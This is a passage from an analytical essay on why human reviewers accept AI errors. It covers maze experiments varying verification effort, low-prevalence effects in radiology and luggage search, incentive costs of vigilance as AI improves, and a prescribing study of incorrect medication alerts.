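The formulas assume that an output contains at most one important error and is sound once repaired. But an investment memo with fifty claims can easily contain several errors, and a reviewer who finds one has reason to suspect others. The formulas also assume that reviewers raise no false alarms and recognise every error they come across. A reviewer who doesn't know the difference between operating cash flow and free cash flow won't recognise an error that confuses the two, however long they spend, so *k* is in effect infinite for that error.

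Finally, the reviewer has to know *q*, *k* and *c* before starting. Beliefs about the error rate can be badly wrong. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) represents these beliefs as part of a loop in which people act on a belief about the AI, see the outcome and update the belief. It treats collective overreliance as a population's shift from verifying outputs to using them unchecked. The time a check will take is also uncertain. The analyst may have to open several of the documents before learning whether the loan conclusion will take twenty minutes or a whole afternoon to check.

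## Experiments that make answers harder to check

Researchers can test whether people weigh the effort of checking in this way by making a check harder or easier and watching what people do. Vasconcelos and colleagues did this with mazes, in five studies with 731 online participants. Each maze had four exits, only one of which could be reached. An AI suggested an exit, and the participant then chose one.

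The simulated AI suggested the right exit exactly 80% of the time. People working alone in pilot tests chose correctly 83.5% of the time, so neither was much better overall. Easy mazes were grids of 10×10 squares, medium ones 25×25 and hard ones 50×50. Participants learned whether their answers were right during practice, but not during the test.

In Study 1, half of the 340 participants saw only the AI's suggested exit, and the other half also saw its path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall, so participants could find the mistake by tracing the highlight. Participants without the highlight had to solve the maze to check the suggestion.

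### Why the mazes had four exits

A person who ignores the AI can still pick the same wrong exit by coincidence. With two exits, anyone who makes a mistake when the AI is wrong picks the same exit as the AI, because there is only one wrong exit. With four exits, a person who ignores the AI and makes a mistake picks the AI's wrong exit a third of the time, if mistakes are spread evenly over the three wrong exits.

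Suppose a share *r* of people copy the AI's wrong answer and the rest work alone, making mistakes at a rate *e*. With *m* exits, the measured overreliance rate is

*r* + (1 − *r*) × *e* / (*m* − 1)

If 20% of people copy the AI and the others are wrong 30% of the time, measured overreliance is 44% with two exits and 28% with four. This matters most when researchers compare easy tasks with hard ones. With two exits, people's extra mistakes on hard tasks could raise measured overreliance from 20% to 44% even if they copy the AI no more often. Many experiments on AI advice could have this problem because they use tasks with two possible answers, such as judging whether a film review is positive.

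### Larger mazes, more accepted errors

*When Do XAI Methods Work?* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022), an earlier report of Study 1, gives the coefficients of the study's statistical model. These imply the following overreliance rates for an average participant on an average maze.

| Maze | Suggested exit only | Suggested exit and highlighted path |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (10×10) | 0.3% | 0.3% |
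| Medium (25×25) | 20% | 9% |
| Hard (50×50) | 67% | 27% |

The raw averages are probably less extreme, because participants varied and the model's estimates are for a typical participant. Still, people almost never accepted a wrong exit in an easy maze, but when they had only the AI's suggestion, they accepted about two-thirds of the wrong exits in hard mazes.

The highlighted path clearly reduced overreliance only in the hard mazes. Vasconcelos and colleagues had predicted a reduction in the medium mazes too, and estimated overreliance there fell from 20% to 9%. But the data are compatible with anything from a fall to about 3% to a rise to about 25%, a range too wide to confirm the reduction or rule it out.

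Vasconcelos and colleagues explain the lack of difference on the easy mazes by saying that a highlight saves little effort there. That is plausible, but the easy mazes are also a weak test of the highlights, because overreliance was already close to zero and had little room to fall.

The same people did the easy and medium mazes, while a different group did the hard ones. Each person in the hard group saw only 15 test mazes, three of them with wrong suggestions. Vasconcelos and colleagues formally tested the rise in overreliance only between easy and medium mazes, although the further rise in hard mazes is large.

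### Changing the explanation and the reward

In Study 2, Vasconcelos and colleagues made the AI's explanation harder to use by giving 170 new participants the path as written directions ("left, left, up, right") instead of a highlight. To find a mistake, participants had to match each word to a step in the maze. The odds of accepting a wrong exit were about five times as high with written directions as with highlights, in both medium and hard mazes. Written directions did not reduce overreliance at any level of difficulty compared with no explanation, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023).

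This is better evidence than Study 1 about the effect of checking effort, because the maze, the suggested exit and the AI's mistake stayed the same while the work needed to find the mistake changed. The main weakness is that Vasconcelos and colleagues recruited the written-directions group separately and compared it with the highlight group from Study 1. Randomly assigning participants to the two formats would have been more reliable.

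Study 3 used only hard mazes and made the AI's mistakes easier to see. For 16 new participants, the highlight stopped where the AI's path hit a wall. For another 15, it continued past the wall in blue. Participants overrelied less with the shortened highlight than with a bare suggestion, but not clearly less than with the ordinary highlight. Nobody who saw the blue highlight accepted a wrong exit.

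Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that overreliance has no fixed minimum, but fifteen people with three wrong suggestions each made only 45 relevant decisions. Even if those decisions were independent, a true overreliance rate of 6% would produce no errors in about one in sixteen such experiments. The blue highlight also left participants little to check. An AI that could mark its own mistakes this way would already have the information it needed to reject its answer. The result is reassuring in that people don't follow an AI when they can see it is wrong, but few real outputs make errors this obvious.

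In Study 4, each of 114 participants did some hard mazes for a bonus of 1 cent per correct answer and others for 50 cents. The odds of accepting a wrong exit were about 2.5 times as high with the smaller bonus and about 12 times as high without the highlight. For someone who would otherwise accept two-thirds of the wrong exits, the larger bonus would reduce the rate to about 44% and the highlight to about 14%.

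If people deferred purely out of habit, the extra 49 cents would have made no difference, so the study supports the view that deference is partly an economic choice. It also suggests that making a check easier can reduce deference more than paying people to do a hard one, although a bonus large enough to matter to someone's income might have a stronger effect.

Study 5 measured how much people valued explanations. Its 76 participants made five choices between earning 100 credits for a maze with only the AI's suggestion and earning fewer credits for one with an explanation too. The price of the explanation rose or fell depending on their previous choices. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues' earlier report, people gave up about 27 credits for a highlighted path in a medium maze and about 10 in an easy one. In another comparison that used only medium mazes, they gave up about 25 credits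 for a highlighted path and 7 for written directions.

The amounts were tiny, since 100 credits were worth ten cents in medium mazes and five in easy ones. Still, people paid more for the explanations that saved more work. Their choices don't show whether they bought a highlighted path to check the suggestion or just to finish sooner.

### Longer material is not always harder to check

Before using mazes, Vasconcelos and colleagues preregistered two studies in which people answered questions about Wikipedia articles with an AI's help. The easy version had one paragraph of text and the hard version had five. The effects looked small, so the researchers stopped both studies early.

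The researchers suspect that the hard version wasn't hard enough. When asked how they had used the AI, at least 7 of 17 people in one study's hard condition, and 17 of 57 in the other's, mentioned skimming, scanning or searching the text. Five paragraphs take longer to read than one, but finding a keyword in them takes little extra work. Similarly, an analyst can search a 200-page filing to check a revenue figure almost as quickly as a 20-page one.

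After a more ordinary task failed to show the effect, Vasconcelos and colleagues chose the maze, partly because its difficulty was easy to control. The maze studies show that harder checks can greatly increase overreliance, but not how often everyday review tasks are hard enough for this to happen. In pilot studies, even small changes, such as adding a progress bar or stating the AI's accuracy, altered the results.

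### Advice on hard questions

Gino and Moore's *Effects of Task Difficulty on Use of Advice* (2006; journal version 2007) reports two studies in which people gave advice too much weight on hard tasks and too little on easy ones. This happened whether they received the advice automatically or had to ask for it.

That evidence is now doubtful. Many Co-Authors' web page *Effects Of Task Difficulty On Use Of Advice* covers where the paper's data came from. Moore wrote there in 2024 that he believed Gino had collected, entered and analysed the data, that he had never had access to the raw data, and that a replication had failed to confirm the results. He was unsure what to think about the paper's claims, so the case that people rely more on advice for hard tasks has to rest on other experiments.

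In three online experiments with about 1,500 people, participants guessed how many people were in a photograph, saw advice and could then change their guess. The experimenters attributed the advice either to an algorithm or to the average guess of 5,000 people, but otherwise kept it the same. Participants moved further towards the advice when the photographs showed larger crowds, which were harder to count. This increase was nearly 4 percentage points greater when the advice was attributed to the algorithm. Earlier experiments had found that difficulty either didn't affect this preference for algorithms or reduced it.

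In the first two of these experiments, the advice was always correct. People who relied on it more gave better answers, so the experiments show greater acceptance but not greater overreliance. Counting thousands of faces was also impractical, so participants had to decide how much to trust the advice with no realistic way to check it.

Newer studies have looked at language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes an experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues in which people researched consumer products with either an AI search tool or an ordinary search engine. People using the AI tool tended to accept its first answer, even on difficult tasks where accuracy was low.

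*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) compares people's accuracy with and without AI help on 122 questions on which the AI had low confidence. The AI got 46 of them right and 76 wrong. Showing people the AI's two leading answers greatly improved their accuracy on the questions it got right but brought no meaningful gain on those it got wrong. When people saw the AI's answers, they adopted wrong ones more often than not. The paper treats this pattern as overreliance, but a lack of improvement is weaker evidence of harm than if people had done worse with the AI's answers than alone.

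The two language-model studies suggest that people still accept modern AI's wrong answers to hard questions. They don't show that the effort of checking is the reason because, unlike the maze design, neither study keeps the question the same while changing the work needed to check the answer.

Harder tasks don't always make people more likely to accept an AI's answers. *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment by Cao and Huang in which people looked at an AI's recommendations for longer on harder tasks but didn't agree with them more often. Checking the recommendations may have become harder but still been worth the effort.

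### Effort or ability

Harder questions usually take more work to check, and reviewers are also less likely to answer them correctly on their own. Either can lead people to accept what the AI suggests. An analyst might approve an AI's conclusion about a loan because reading five documents to check it would take all afternoon, or because they doubt they would reach a better conclusion after reading them. Making the documents quicker to search would help in the first case but might do little in the second.

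Maze size doesn't separate these explanations. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the mazes on six people, keeping an easy maze only if all six solved it and a medium or hard maze only if at least one person failed. This selection made people less accurate on the larger mazes, while the AI was right 80% of the time on every size. Participants could expect to do better than the AI on easy mazes, but may have had good reason to think the AI would do better than they could on hard ones.

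People's own mistakes can't account for all of the overreliance in hard mazes. Someone who guesses at random picks the AI's wrong exit 25% of the time. Even if everyone who didn't copy the AI had guessed, 56% of people would have had to copy it for the overreliance rate to reach 67%. This calculation doesn't show why they copied it. They may have wanted to save effort or doubted their own ability.

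Comparing highlights with written directions is a better test of whether the work of checking matters, because the format of an explanation doesn't change a person's chance of solving the maze without it. The comparison comes close to varying only the work of checking, which the studies in Lyell and Coiera's review could not do. Since overreliance changed with the format, the work of checking probably affects overreliance even when ability stays the same.

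Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, varied how hard a decision was without adding work. They asked 200 people to read short biographies and choose each person's profession from five options, including surgeon, physician and professor. Some biographies clearly fitted one profession, while others fitted several. An ambiguous biography takes about as long to read as a clear one, but the reader is less sure of the answer.

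To measure difficulty, Zhang and colleagues recorded how often people without AI help chose the most popular answer. If *a* is that share, the difficulty score is

1 − (*a* − 0.2) / 0.8

The difficulty score is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when the answers are spread evenly over the five professions. The 14 biographies that the AI got wrong had scores from 0.1 to 0.66. People agreed with the AI's wrong answers much more often as the score rose, so difficulty can increase overreliance even when checking takes no extra work.

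Some of that increase may come from people's own mistakes, so Zhang and colleagues compared the results with the choices people made without AI. At every level of difficulty, seeing the AI's wrong answer made people more likely to choose it.

Highlighting the words that had influenced the AI reduced overreliance only for easy biographies, whereas highlighting a path helped even in hard mazes. Someone can see that the path crosses a wall without having to solve the maze. A highlighted word doesn't help a reader check the AI's answer if they can't tell whether the word suggests a surgeon or a physician.

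Researchers can also vary ability by training people. In *Taking advice*, Harvey and Fischer (1997) gave participants low, medium or high levels of training on the same task and then offered them advice. People took more advice from advisers who were more experienced than they were, and the amount depended on the size of the gap. This suggests that people rely on advice partly to make up for their own lack of skill. But training probably also makes checking faster, so it doesn't isolate ability as well as ambiguous biographies do.

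A further complication is that difficulty and tight deadlines can lead people to think less carefully even without AI support, according to research cited in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026). The paper also points out that someone with little motivation can seem to overrely on an AI when they are just putting little effort into the task.

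The harm from overreliance depends on what people would have done instead. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* describes a simulation in which artificial decision-makers overrelied most when a poor AI did hard tasks. But their regret, a measure of how much they lost through their choices, was only moderate because they would also have done badly alone. This result follows from the simulation's assumptions and isn't evidence about real people.

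### When people reject advice

People sometimes avoid AI advice even when it would help them, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that seeing an algorithm make a mistake could cause this. Vasconcelos and colleagues therefore withheld feedback during the maze tests, so their results describe people who weren't finding out how often the AI had misled them. With feedback after every hard maze, participants might have become more willing to reject its suggestions.

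In the photograph experiments, people also reacted more strongly to bad algorithms than to bad crowds. In the third experiment, half of the advice was twice the true number. People gave bad advice less weight than good advice, by about 11 percentage points when the advice came from a crowd and about 14 points when it came from an algorithm.

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites two sets of experiments in which people thought an AI was less accurate if its errors were on easy tasks. Those experiments measured beliefs about accuracy, and people who think less of an AI don't always use it less. Still, an analyst who finds a wrong revenue figure may well become suspicious of the loan conclusion on the same page. If only the loan conclusion is wrong, the analyst may never discover the error, and so has no reason to become suspicious.

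People's opinions of their own ability can make them more or less likely to accept advice. Zhang and colleagues describe work by Chiang and Yin in which people relied more on an AI for unfamiliar kinds of cases because they thought they were worse at those cases. Harvey and Fischer found that even experienced people took some advice from novices, apparently because they were reluctant to refuse help completely. An expert who is confident in their own answer may still reject advice that a beginner would accept, even if neither checks it.

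In the maze studies, participants had to choose an exit, so if they rejected the AI's suggestion, they still had to solve the maze or guess. Someone unwilling to solve it would be right 80% of the time by accepting the suggestion, but less than 7% of the time by rejecting it and guessing among the other three exits. This difference would also encourage people to accept suggestions they couldn't easily check.

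Many real decisions offer an easier way to reject an AI's answer. If the purchasing manager could sign a one-year contract instead of a three-year one, the analyst might cut the conclusion about the loan without opening any of the five documents. The brief would lose a conclusion that was probably right, but the manager would no longer depend on it. If the manager insists on an answer about the loan by the end of the day, the difficulty of checking it instead gives the analyst a reason to accept the AI's conclusion.

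## How reviewers come to believe the AI is rarely wrong

Reviewers who weigh the effort of checking against the chance of an error must estimate how often the AI is wrong. They base much of that estimate on the errors they have already found. But they seldom learn of errors in outputs they didn't check, so reviewers who check less find fewer errors, conclude that the AI makes fewer, and check later outputs even less.

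Naito (2026) points out in *Flow-by-Flow* that an organisation can also come to believe the AI is rarely wrong, because it sees only the errors its reviewers detect. Suppose an AI writes 1,000 briefs and 50 contain an error. Reviewers who catch 80% of the errors report 40. If they become careless and catch only 20%, they report 10 and miss 40. The AI then appears to make a quarter as many errors as before, although it hasn't changed.

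This loop is stronger when errors are hard to find. The table shows the search model's results for an AI that is wrong 5% of the time. As before, an error takes up 10 minutes if it is found and repaired, and 600 if it escapes. The analyst starts with a correct estimate of the error rate and checks for the length of time that is best given that estimate. After many outputs, the analyst replaces the estimate with the share of outputs in which they found an error, and so counts every missed error as a correct output.

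| Round | Believed error rate (5 minutes to find an error) | Checking time | Believed error rate (10 minutes to find an error) | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 8.9 minutes | 5.0% | 10.8 minutes |
| 2 | 4.2% | 7.9 minutes | 3.3% | 6.7 minutes |
| 3 | 4.0% | 7.7 minutes | 2.4% | 3.6 minutes |
| 4 | 3.9% | 7.7 minutes | 1.5% | none |

With the easier check, the belief settles at about 3.9%, and the share of wrong outputs accepted rises only from 17% to 22%. With the harder check, the analyst stops checking in the fourth round and accepts every wrong output from then on. Since the analyst no longer finds any errors, further reviewing cannot correct the belief.

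People rarely know what share of errors they miss, and they have the least chance of learning it when a check is hard. If they knew that a check caught only half of the errors, they could estimate the total by doubling the number found.

Some errors that reviewers miss surface later. A colleague who opens the company's annual filing for another reason may notice that the brief gave the wrong revenue. A false conclusion about the loan would take eighteen months to cause trouble, and by then nobody may connect it with the brief. The supplier might also repay the loan by borrowing again, which would make the false conclusion look right.

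*Is Your Machine Better Than You?* presents a mathematical model of someone who supervises a machine in high-stakes decisions, such as whether to perform a biopsy, and learns whether the machine was right only if they decide to act. In some conditions, this missing feedback leads the supervisor to believe wrongly that the machine is better than they are. In others, the supervisor never decides which is better and keeps overruling the machine regularly.

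### What a run of correct outputs proves

An AI that gets 5% of its briefs wrong has a 36% chance of producing twenty correct ones in a row. An analyst who has checked twenty briefs and found nothing wrong may therefore feel entitled to stop checking before the evidence justifies it.

The usual way to decide how many correct outputs are enough is to ask how surprising the run would be if the error rate were too high. If the highest tolerable error rate is *q*, the chance of *n* correct outputs in a row at that rate is (1 − *q*)^*n*. Bringing this chance down to 5% takes about

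*n* = 3 / *q*

Lijo's figure of 352 drafts corresponds to a tolerated error rate of 0.85%. By the same method, twenty clean drafts rule out only error rates above about 14%.

Someone has to check every one of those drafts, since a lack of complaints doesn't show that a draft is correct. If each check catches only half of the errors, the analyst needs about 700 clean drafts instead of 352. At an hour each, 352 checks of conclusions like the one about the loan would take nearly nine working weeks. Checking 352 revenue figures would be much quicker, but it would reveal little about the AI's conclusions on loans. A reviewer may still trust the AI's hard claims more because of its good record on easy ones, which are the ones they have checked.

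A record of correct outputs can also justify not checking. In Lijo's test of AI reviewers, one AI drafted 140 briefs without a mistake. If the briefs are independent, its error rate is below 2.1% with 95% confidence. At the costs Lijo had set, a full check was worthwhile only if the error rate was above 4.5%, and about 67 briefs without a mistake would have been enough to show that it was lower.

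### Rare errors are easier to miss

Even reviewers who look for an AI's errors may miss a larger share of them when the AI is good, because the errors are rare. People who search X-rays or luggage miss a larger share of targets when the targets are rare.

The most realistic evidence comes from breast cancer screening. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal work over nine months, slowly enough that only about 1% of patients appeared to have cancer. Nine months after the last cases were added, six of the hospital's radiologists read all 100, half of them with cancer, in one session of about three hours. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers in normal work and 12% in the session. All six readers in the session found seven of the fifteen cancers missed earlier, so faint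 images don't explain many of the misses.

The two settings differed in more than how common cancer was. The radiologists knew the session was a study, while in the clinic they believed they were reading real patients' scans. Evans and colleagues argue that this belief should have made them more careful in the clinic, which would make the result more striking. The researchers couldn't test rarity alone, because radiologists would notice if half of their ordinary patients had cancer.

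In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded more evidence before reporting one, and their decision threshold rose by about 1.8 standard deviations. Their sensitivity, or ability to tell a target from a harmless object, didn't reliably change. Smaller studies tended to report larger threshold shifts, which suggests the average may be too high.

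A higher threshold for reporting a target is often sensible, because a doubtful mark is more likely to be harmless when real targets are rare. A leading account of these searches adds a second threshold, which sets how long people look before giving up. Mind wandering may also contribute to misses. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people with targets in either 10% or 50% of searches and attributed most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. If distracted people report "nothing here" by default, their results can look much like those of people using a higher threshold.

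Most laboratory studies use targets that appear in 2% to 5% of searches, but a good AI may make a particular kind of mistake far less often. Mitroff and Biggs (2014), in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches in a phone game about airport security. Each tenfold drop in how often an item appeared lowered the detection rate by a similar amount, and players found very few of the rarest items.

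These results should be applied to AI review cautiously, because in many of the experiments people were told after every search whether they had been right. Caruso and colleagues found that the threshold shifted more with this feedback than without it. Feedback teaches people that targets are rare, whereas people without it may wonder whether they are missing some.

*Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025) tested novices and medical professionals on pictures of blood cells, some of a kind that often indicates leukaemia. When the share of pictures showing these cells fell from half to a fifth, both groups raised their thresholds for identifying them if they received feedback. Without feedback, their thresholds changed little or not at all.

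Reviewers may therefore avoid the effect if they treat silence as a lack of information rather than as confirmation. According to earlier work that Lyu and colleagues describe, telling people how common targets are can also produce the effect without feedback. A supplier's claim that its AI is 99% accurate could plausibly do the same.

Once people expect targets to be rare, they may not notice when targets become common. Twelve of the novices did the part with feedback first, so they had learned that abnormal cells were rare. They then saw 120 pictures without feedback, half of them abnormal, and their thresholds didn't come down. If a company moves its AI from simple briefs to harder ones, reviewers who learned to expect few errors could have the same problem.

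### Fluent wording

When reviewers can't easily judge the content of an output, they may judge it by its wording. Naito cites research showing that people tend to believe text that is easy to process, and points out that AI systems write fluently whether or not they are accurate. A muddled paragraph about the loan agreement may be a sign that the junior colleague who wrote it didn't understand the agreement, but an AI that misunderstands the agreement can still write a clear paragraph.

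Fluency can also hide what kind of claim the reviewer is reading. Naito argues that a reviewer must first work out whether a passage states a fact, an inference or an opinion, because each calls for a different check. The brief might use the same confident tone for a fact, such as revenue of $412 million, and an inference, such as the supplier's ability to repay its loan.

Readers are sometimes wary of AI writing. In experiments that Naito cites, people rated the same content as less accurate when it was labeled as AI-generated. They did so whether or not the content was true, so the label made them more suspicious without helping them tell true content from false.

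Naito's paper is theoretical and doesn't test whether wording matters more when checking is harder. Wording probably does matter more then, since an analyst who can look up a revenue figure in a minute has little need to guess from the tone whether it's right.

### The cost of too much trust

Lijo uses the search model to calculate how much time is lost when a reviewer underestimates the error rate. Suppose an AI is wrong 20% of the time but the reviewer believes the rate is 2%. If finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, the reviewer should check for about 16 minutes but checks for only 4. Less checking and fewer repairs save about 12 minutes per task. But the share of outputs with an undetected error rises from 0.85% to 8.5%, which adds about 46 minutes of later harm, for a net loss of 33.5 minutes.

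More generally, when the reviewer believes that errors are *m* times rarer than they are, the average loss is

*k* (*m* − 1 − ln *m*)

where *k* is again the mean time to find an error. The formula applies as long as the reviewer still does some checking. The loss grows in proportion to *k*, so the same mistaken belief costs 67 minutes when an error takes 10 minutes to find.

Trusting the AI too little wastes much less time than trusting it too much. If the AI is wrong 2% of the time and the reviewer believes it is wrong 20% of the time, the extra checking wastes about 7 minutes overall. A reviewer who is unsure of the error rate should therefore lean towards checking more. A manager who records only working time will conclude that too much trust wastes less time, because a reviewer who trusts the AI too much finishes sooner.

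Lijo also tested what happens when AI reviewers trust drafts too much, using the briefs with nine financial figures. Of these drafts, 30% contained a wrong figure. When Lijo told the reviewer the true rate, no wrong figure reached the client. When Lijo said the rate was 3%, the reviewer looked up about seven fewer figures on average and looked up none in 29 of 40 reviews. Wrong figures then reached the client in 22.5% of briefs. By the time values in the instructions, the skipped lookups saved about 21 minutes per review but caused 135 minutes of later harm.

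The errors escaped because the reviewer didn't look up the lines that exposed them. Every review that looked up such a line corrected the wrong figure. Lijo also told the reviewer to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified, but in 26 of 40 reviews the reviewer called the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing.

This test shows that a false belief about the error rate can be enough to let errors through, even when the reviewer corrects every error it sees. But this test, too, is not direct evidence about people, who might ignore the stated rate or grow suspicious after finding one error.

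### Paying for vigilance

Correct beliefs don't solve the problem either. Wharton business school professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon argue that keeping people vigilant costs more as AI improves. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox, according to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*.

Suppose a company can't see how hard its reviewers work, so it pays a bonus for each brief that turns out to be correct. A check takes effort worth $5 to the reviewer and always finds the error if there is one. Checking affects the bonus only when the AI is wrong, so it is worth the reviewer's effort only if

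bonus × AI's error rate ≥ $5

The bonus must be at least $100 when the AI is wrong 5% of the time, $500 at 1% and $5,000 at 0.1%. The company has to pay it for nearly every brief, because nearly every brief is correct. If a missed error costs the company $50,000, a check at the 0.1% error rate is worth $50 on average, which is more than the $5 of effort it takes but far less than the $5,000 bonus. A harder check that takes $20 of effort needs four times the bonus.

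Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. If pay rises in proportion to accuracy, the expected pay needed to maintain a given level of effort grows at least as fast as 1/*p*, where *p* is the AI's error rate. More elaborate schemes may slow this growth, but as long as pay depends only on accuracy, the pay needed still rises without limit as errors become rarer. The proof assumes that payments can't be negative. A $5,000 fine for each missed error would give the same incentive as the bonus at little cost to the company, but few employees would accept it.

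The argument also assumes that reviewers care only about pay and effort. Many people take pride in careful work, but the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative doubts that professional norms alone can sustain attention when an AI rarely fails. It says a company could limit its use of advanced AI, accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged.

Harvard D3, a research institute, describes an experiment in which the less reliable AI led to better work. Recruiters assessed job applications with an AI that was about 85% or 75% accurate, and they knew which they had. Those with the 75% version spent longer on each application, checked more of the AI's claims and outperformed those with the 85% version. Since the recruiters knew how accurate their AI was, the experiment doesn't show whether the 75% group was more careful because of what they had heard about the AI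 or because they kept finding its mistakes.

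## What goes wrong during the check

A reviewer can open the evidence and still approve the error. Lyell and Coiera suggested cognitive load as a reason in their 2017 review. Lyell and colleagues tested the idea in their electronic prescribing experiment, using software to log what 120 medical students looked up and what they prescribed.

### Wrong alerts on short and long lists

Each student prescribed for nine invented patients. The screen showed a brief history and a list of medicines, and the student had to prescribe everything on the list except any medicine that would endanger the patient. Every list contained exactly one dangerous medicine. A pharmacist rated the danger as potentially lethal for one patient, serious for five and significant for three. Students could look up any medicine in a standard reference work, and the page on the dangerous one gave enough information to identify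 the problem.

For three of the patients, the software warned correctly about the dangerous medicine. For another three it gave no alerts, and the students knew this. For the last three it gave no warning about the dangerous medicine and a false alarm about a safe one. The students had no time limit, and the researchers had told them that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and to always check the alerts against the reference.

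In each group of three patients, one had a list of eight medicines and two had lists of three. The researchers interrupted the students during one of the short lists, and the table leaves that list out.

| Students who missed the dangerous medicine | Three medicines | Eight medicines |
|---|---|---|
| No alerts | 45.8% | 48.3% |
| Correct alerts | 7.5% | 9.2% |
| Incorrect alerts | 79.2% | 75.0% |

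Correct alerts prevented most misses. Incorrect alerts raised the miss rate by 33 percentage points on short lists and 27 on long ones, so automation bias was strong but did not increase with complexity. False alarms also led 69% of students to withhold a safe medicine from a short list and 64% from a long one.

Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera examined cognitive load in a second paper in 2018, which they summarise in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*. Students found the long lists more demanding, as the researchers had intended. But those who missed the dangerous medicine reported a lower load than those who caught it, the opposite of what one would expect if overload caused the misses. Load made no difference for the false alarms.

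Low load may not have caused the misses. Catching the error takes work, so a student who opened pages and compared them with the patient's history would report more effort than one who typed in the list and moved on. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with students missing errors because they were overwhelmed, and fits better with students cutting the work short.

### Where the students looked

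The logs cover 240 cases for each kind of alert, two per student. Students opened the page on the dangerous medicine in 47.1% of cases with no alerts, but in only 15.4% of cases with incorrect alerts.

When the false alarm appeared, students still used the reference, opening the page on the safe medicine in 48.9% of cases. The alert linked to that page, and after dealing with one alarm, students may feel that they have checked the list. With incorrect alerts, they spent a smaller share of their time on reference pages (27%, against 34% without alerts), but much of the problem seems to be that they checked the wrong medicine.

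Students missed 77% of the dangerous medicines when the alerts were incorrect, compared with 47% without alerts. Fewer visits to the right page account for less than half of this increase. If students had opened it as often as they did without alerts, but otherwise done as badly as they did with incorrect alerts, they would still have missed about 65%.

Much of the remaining difference comes from cases where students never opened the reference page. Without alerts, students caught 54 dangerous medicines in 127 such cases, presumably from what they already knew. With incorrect alerts, they caught only 35 in 203 cases. So the students apparently relied less on both the reference and their own knowledge. Prompting them to open more pages would have addressed only part of the problem.

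### Why longer lists did not lead to more misses

Lyell and colleagues suspect that the long lists weren't hard enough. Students without alerts missed about the same share of dangerous medicines on long and short lists, so the extra length did not make the error much harder to find. But students did find the long lists more demanding. The researchers also tracked a safe medicine, which students without alerts failed to prescribe on 12.5% of long lists and 3.3% of short ones. Some may have thought it was dangerous, and others may just have forgotten one item out of eight.

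Both lists may also have been long enough to discourage checking, as Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera suggest in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*. When the alerts were incorrect, students opened the page on the dangerous medicine for only 17.5% of short lists, so a longer list could not reduce checking much further. Testing this would require a much easier task, perhaps a list with one medicine and one fact about the patient.

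Chance in a small sample is a less likely explanation. By a rough calculation from the reported significance test, the data are hard to reconcile with a rise of more than about 5 percentage points on long lists. Another medical experiment had a similar result. According to Lyell and colleagues, Goddard's general practitioners did worse on difficult cases than on medium ones when they had no advice, but difficulty didn't make them more likely to follow wrong advice.

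If people decide item by item whether a check is worth the effort, then adding items changes none of those decisions. This explanation best fits the other experiments, but it is an inference from the design, and none of the three papers tested it. The long lists added items but barely changed the effort of each lookup. Opening a page took the same clicks whether the list had three medicines or eight. With the longer list, the student had more of the patient's details to compare with the page, but this is a small addition next to searching five company documents.

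Bailey and Scerbo did find that complexity made people miss more, but they had made each check harder. Their easy display had gauges with the danger zone marked. The hard one showed only numbers, and people had to remember the critical values for four kinds of reading. Vasconcelos and colleagues used larger mazes, which also made each check longer. A researcher could test the inference directly by keeping the list at three medicines and burying the relevant warning deeper in each page.

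When students opened the reference, the logs show they spent about 34% of their time in it on short lists and 20% on long ones. The median task took 2 minutes 45 seconds for a short list and 5 minutes 25 seconds for a long one, so they spent very roughly 55 and 63 seconds reading, or about 18 and 8 seconds per medicine. Students were evidently limiting their reading time across the whole list rather than judging each item separately. This did not lead to more errors, perhaps because they skimmed the pages on medicines they already knew to be safe.

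### Looking without seeing

In 37 cases with incorrect alerts, students opened the page that showed the danger, but in 17 of these (45.9%) they prescribed the medicine anyway. Human factors researchers call this "looking but not seeing" and had already observed it in studies of aviation and process control. Manzey and colleagues attribute it to automation bias, arguing that people who rely on an aid think less about the information they look up.

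The prescribing logs only weakly support this explanation. Students who had no alerts to rely on also opened the right page and missed the danger, in 40 of 113 cases (35.4%). The rate was 46% among students with alerts, but that group had only 37 cases, so the difference could easily be chance. Most of these misses in the experiment would probably have happened without any automation.

A student could miss something on an open page for more ordinary reasons. One may have opened the page to look up a dose and never read the part about other drugs. Another may have read all of it but not connected a warning about kidney disease with a test result in the patient's history. Most of the students rated their own knowledge of medicines as only fair.

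People can also see the evidence and judge it wrongly. In 8.3% of the cases with correct alerts, students prescribed the dangerous medicine anyway. Many had noticed the problem but dismissed it. When the software made them give a reason, they wrote that the patient already took the medicine regularly or needed it for the condition it treats.

When an organisation audits its reviewers, a record that an analyst opened the loan agreement is a weak guarantee that the analyst caught the AI's errors. Experienced professionals might, however, miss far fewer errors than students do.

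### Interruptions and deadlines

The load in the prescribing experiment came mostly from the task itself. Researchers can also add load from outside the task, as Lyell and colleagues did when their system interrupted students who were reading about a medicine and gave them a different task. The students had to find three pieces of information and remember them long enough to calculate a dose. With incorrect alerts, 79.3% of interrupted students missed the dangerous medicine, almost exactly the same share as without the interruption.

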